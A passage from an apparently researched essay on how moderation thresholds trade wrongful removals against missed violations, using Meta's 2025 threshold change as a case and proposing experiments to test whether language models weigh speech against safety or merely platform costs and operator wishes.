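In January 2025, Meta deliberately raised its removal thresholds. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented the change as a return to the company's roots in free expression. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation* quotes him explaining that the filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts. If a filter's threshold rose from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, its cost ratio would fall from 0.25 to 0.11.

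Meta has since reported fewer mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and said the company had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Meta then began publishing global precision, the share of removals that are correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%.

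An observer can infer little from these figures about how much the threshold changed. A company can halve its mistakes by removing half as much content, even if the same share of removals is wrong, and Meta did act on less content in a range of policy areas. It also switched off some error-prone systems, gave other classifiers additional signals and sometimes required several layers of review. Precision also depends on the number of clear violations, as in the earlier comparison of hate speech and self-harm posts. By the same reasoning as the earlier bounds, a precision of 91% shows only that R is at least 9/91, or about 0.1.

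A higher threshold should also leave more violating content online. Meta tracks this with prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that go to violating content. Meta reports that prevalence changed little for most kinds of violation but roughly tripled for violent and graphic content on Facebook. Some of the figures below come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
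|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewer training and review |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributes only part of this rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Its explanations may be right, but outsiders can't easily check them. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals. Someone who estimated Meta's ratio then could have mistaken the bug for a change in priorities.

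Outside studies suggest larger harms, but they can't isolate the effect of the threshold either. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers tripled. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a study whose sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments. If the fourfold figure is a count, the share of comments containing threats or hate speech rose only about 1.6-fold. The researchers also attribute part of the rise to users seeing more political content. 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy* describes a survey of people in protected groups, whose experience may have been very different from other users'.

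Meta's motive is harder to establish than the change itself. Zuckerberg spoke of free expression, but Meta also mentioned "subjecting too many people to frustrating enforcement actions" in its first report on the results, which sounds more like a concern about annoyed users. Either reason would justify the same higher threshold. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, adds in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta announced the changes hastily and shared no public information about any prior human rights review.

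Meta's stated values don't show how it weighs speech against safety. According to Douek, a Facebook vice president called expression "paramount" in 2019 and listed authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity as reasons to limit it. Meta's 2026 standards list the same four values alongside people's voice, even though the company changed its thresholds in between. A developer with almost any ratio can honestly say it values both speech and safety, so a general statement against excessive caution is weak evidence of where its model's threshold lies.

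### Acting as if the model had a preference

Economists often describe people as acting as if they maximized something, without assuming that anyone does the calculation. Yamin and colleagues treat language models similarly. They ask whether one set of costs can reproduce a model's decisions and predict how it will respond to an intervention, and they don't assume that the model pursues goals.

The diagnosis study tested this by stating particular costs in the prompt. It first simulated a rational agent with the model's stated probabilities and recovered costs, then replaced those costs with the ones in the prompt. This gave a predicted reduction in losses, which the study compared with the actual reduction when the model received that prompt. The study concludes that recovered costs help to predict the benefit of changing a model's priorities, even when the model isn't fully consistent.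 But the original costs did not predict the effect of supplying better probabilities, so the "as if" description works for some interventions and not others.

A platform often doesn't need to know whether a model values free speech. To predict how many permitted posts the model will remove next month, the platform needs only a ratio that still holds for next month's posts.

The best evidence that models actually weigh values, rather than only behaving as if they do, comes from their internal activations. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) looked for value priorities in the activations of five models. It gives each value a loading, and the difference between two loadings represents the model's priority when those values conflict. Loadings from some pairs of values predicted priorities for unseen pairs, especially in conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy. Changing the activations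 to alter these priorities also shifted the trade-offs of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method failed for some values that had few connections to others. If a similar change to a model's priority between speech and safety moved its removal threshold but left its stated violation probabilities unchanged, that would be good evidence of a real preference.

The main evidence against attributing values to a model is that its preferences in one setting often don't carry over to another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four areas, including countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, but the paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. An evaluator could likewise find a ratio that predicts a model's moderation labels very well but has no influence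 on anything else the model does.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in three social dilemmas. In the control condition, the models appeared more concerned about other people and the environment in tasks designed to elicit their preferences than in the games themselves. But choices in one game helped predict choices in another. This supports the earlier case for inferring R from labels, at least when the goal is to predict similar decisions.

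*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. The priority of most values shifted in a fairly consistent direction across models. Eight of the ten models moved the same way on self-direction, probably the value closest to free expression, but no more than five did on security. A model's general ranking of freedom and security is therefore a poor guide to how it will weigh them when moderating a particular post.

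Earlier findings were also mixed. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Seror in which models made moral choices as if guided by a fairly stable utility function. It also cites work that found irregular decision boundaries when models chose between money and comfort. None of these studies tested moderation. They are stronger evidence against inferring a general value from one task than against using a ratio to predict similar labels.

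### Tests that could separate speech and safety from other costs

An evaluator can test what a ratio contains by changing what is at stake in a post while keeping its violation probability fixed. A conjoint experiment suits this well, as long as the violation probability p is one of the features. Let V be 1 if the speech is especially valuable and 0 otherwise, and let H be 1 if a violation would do severe harm and 0 otherwise. The removal curve becomes

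ln[Pr(remove) / Pr(keep)] = k(p − t) − uV + dH

Here u and d measure how strongly the model responds to the value of the speech and to the harm. The threshold is t + (uV − dH)/k. With k = 10, t = 0.3, u = 1 and d = 1.5, the thresholds and ratios are:

| | Ordinary speech | Valuable speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild harm** | t = 0.30, R = 2.3 | t = 0.40, R = 1.5 |
| **Severe harm** | t = 0.15, R = 5.7 | t = 0.25, R = 3.0 |

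To vary only the value of the speech, the evaluator needs posts that would do about the same harm if they broke the rule. Suppose a spam policy bans automated posting, and an account has shared the same link 12 times in an hour. The link leads either to a petition against closing a local school or to a discount on sunglasses. Leaving up either one would be a minor nuisance, but a model that gives weight to speech should require more evidence before removing the petition. The evaluator also has to get the model's violation probability for each version, because the model may estimate that petitioners are less likely to use bots.

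The evaluator can vary the harm while keeping the author, topic and purpose the same. For example, under a rule against false safety advice, a post could claim that a certain berry is safe to eat. If the claim is false, the berry causes a stomach ache in one version and liver failure in the other. The claim is equally doubtful in both. A lower threshold for removing the post about the more dangerous berry would show that the model responds to harm, but not that it weighs that harm against speech. The platform's legal exposure might also rise with the harm.

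Audience size is a poor feature to vary in either test. A larger audience makes a permitted post more valuable and a violating one more harmful, so wrongful removal and wrongful retention both become worse. If both become twice as bad, R stays the same.

Swapping the political viewpoint tests whether a model protects speech in general or only some speech. For example, the evaluator could change only the governor's party in a harsh post about a Republican governor. As when swapping targeted groups, the evaluator should check whether the model's stated violation probabilities explain any difference in its decisions. The reference panel should be politically balanced, and the evaluator should report results by topic because opposite biases on immigration and gun control could cancel out.

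*Illusory interparty disagreement* is a useful template. In December 2023, it showed 3,357 Americans posts about racial or ethnic groups, varying the posts' target and severity and their writer's party and position in society. It asked what participants would do with the posts without using the word "censor", which could have had partisan associations. Prompts for a model should avoid the word for the same reason.

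Finally, the evaluator can extend the earlier control that states the consequences of a removal, by also stating who bears the cost of each error. The comparison is with a prompt that leaves this out. Costs to people and costs to the platform then lead to different predictions:

| Statement in the prompt | If the model weighs speech against safety | If the model weighs costs to the platform |
|---|---|---|
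| A wrongly removed post stays down, and its author can't publish it elsewhere | Threshold rises | Little change |
| The platform restores wrongly removed posts within a minute, but each appeal is expensive | Threshold falls | Threshold rises |
| A violating post left up reaches the people it targets, and the platform faces no penalty | Threshold falls | Threshold rises |
| Only auditors can see a violating post left up, but each one brings a fine | Threshold rises | Threshold falls |

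The last three statements are the most useful, because the threshold should move in opposite directions under the two explanations. They also make it harder for a model to pass by reacting to any mention of harm. To check for deference, the evaluator can add a statement that the operator would rather leave doubtful posts up. If this moves the threshold much more than the statements about authors and readers do, the ratio probably depends mainly on instructions.

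These effects could be small. Suppose a model has a ratio of 4, and speech makes up a quarter of the weight it gives to wrongful removal. Doubling the value of the speech would raise that weight by 25%, which would lower the ratio to 3.2 and raise the threshold from 0.20 to about 0.24. If decisions are as noisy as in the earlier worked example, the evaluator would need roughly 800 posts in each version to detect the change. Using the same posts in both versions should reduce that number.

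The results would support different claims:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The ratio predicts new labels, but none of these changes moves the threshold | A useful prediction, with no evidence of a preference |
| The threshold follows only the platform's costs or the operator's wishes | A preference between errors, or deference, that doesn't concern speech and safety |
| The threshold falls as harm to people rises but ignores the value of the speech | A concern for safety, weighed against something other than speech |
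| The threshold responds to both harm and the value of speech, in the same way for every viewpoint | A weighting of speech against safety |
| The threshold depends on viewpoint even when the model's stated probabilities are equal | A weighting that favours some political speech |

The evaluator should write down these predictions before collecting any labels, because almost any pattern of shifts is easy to explain as a preference afterwards.
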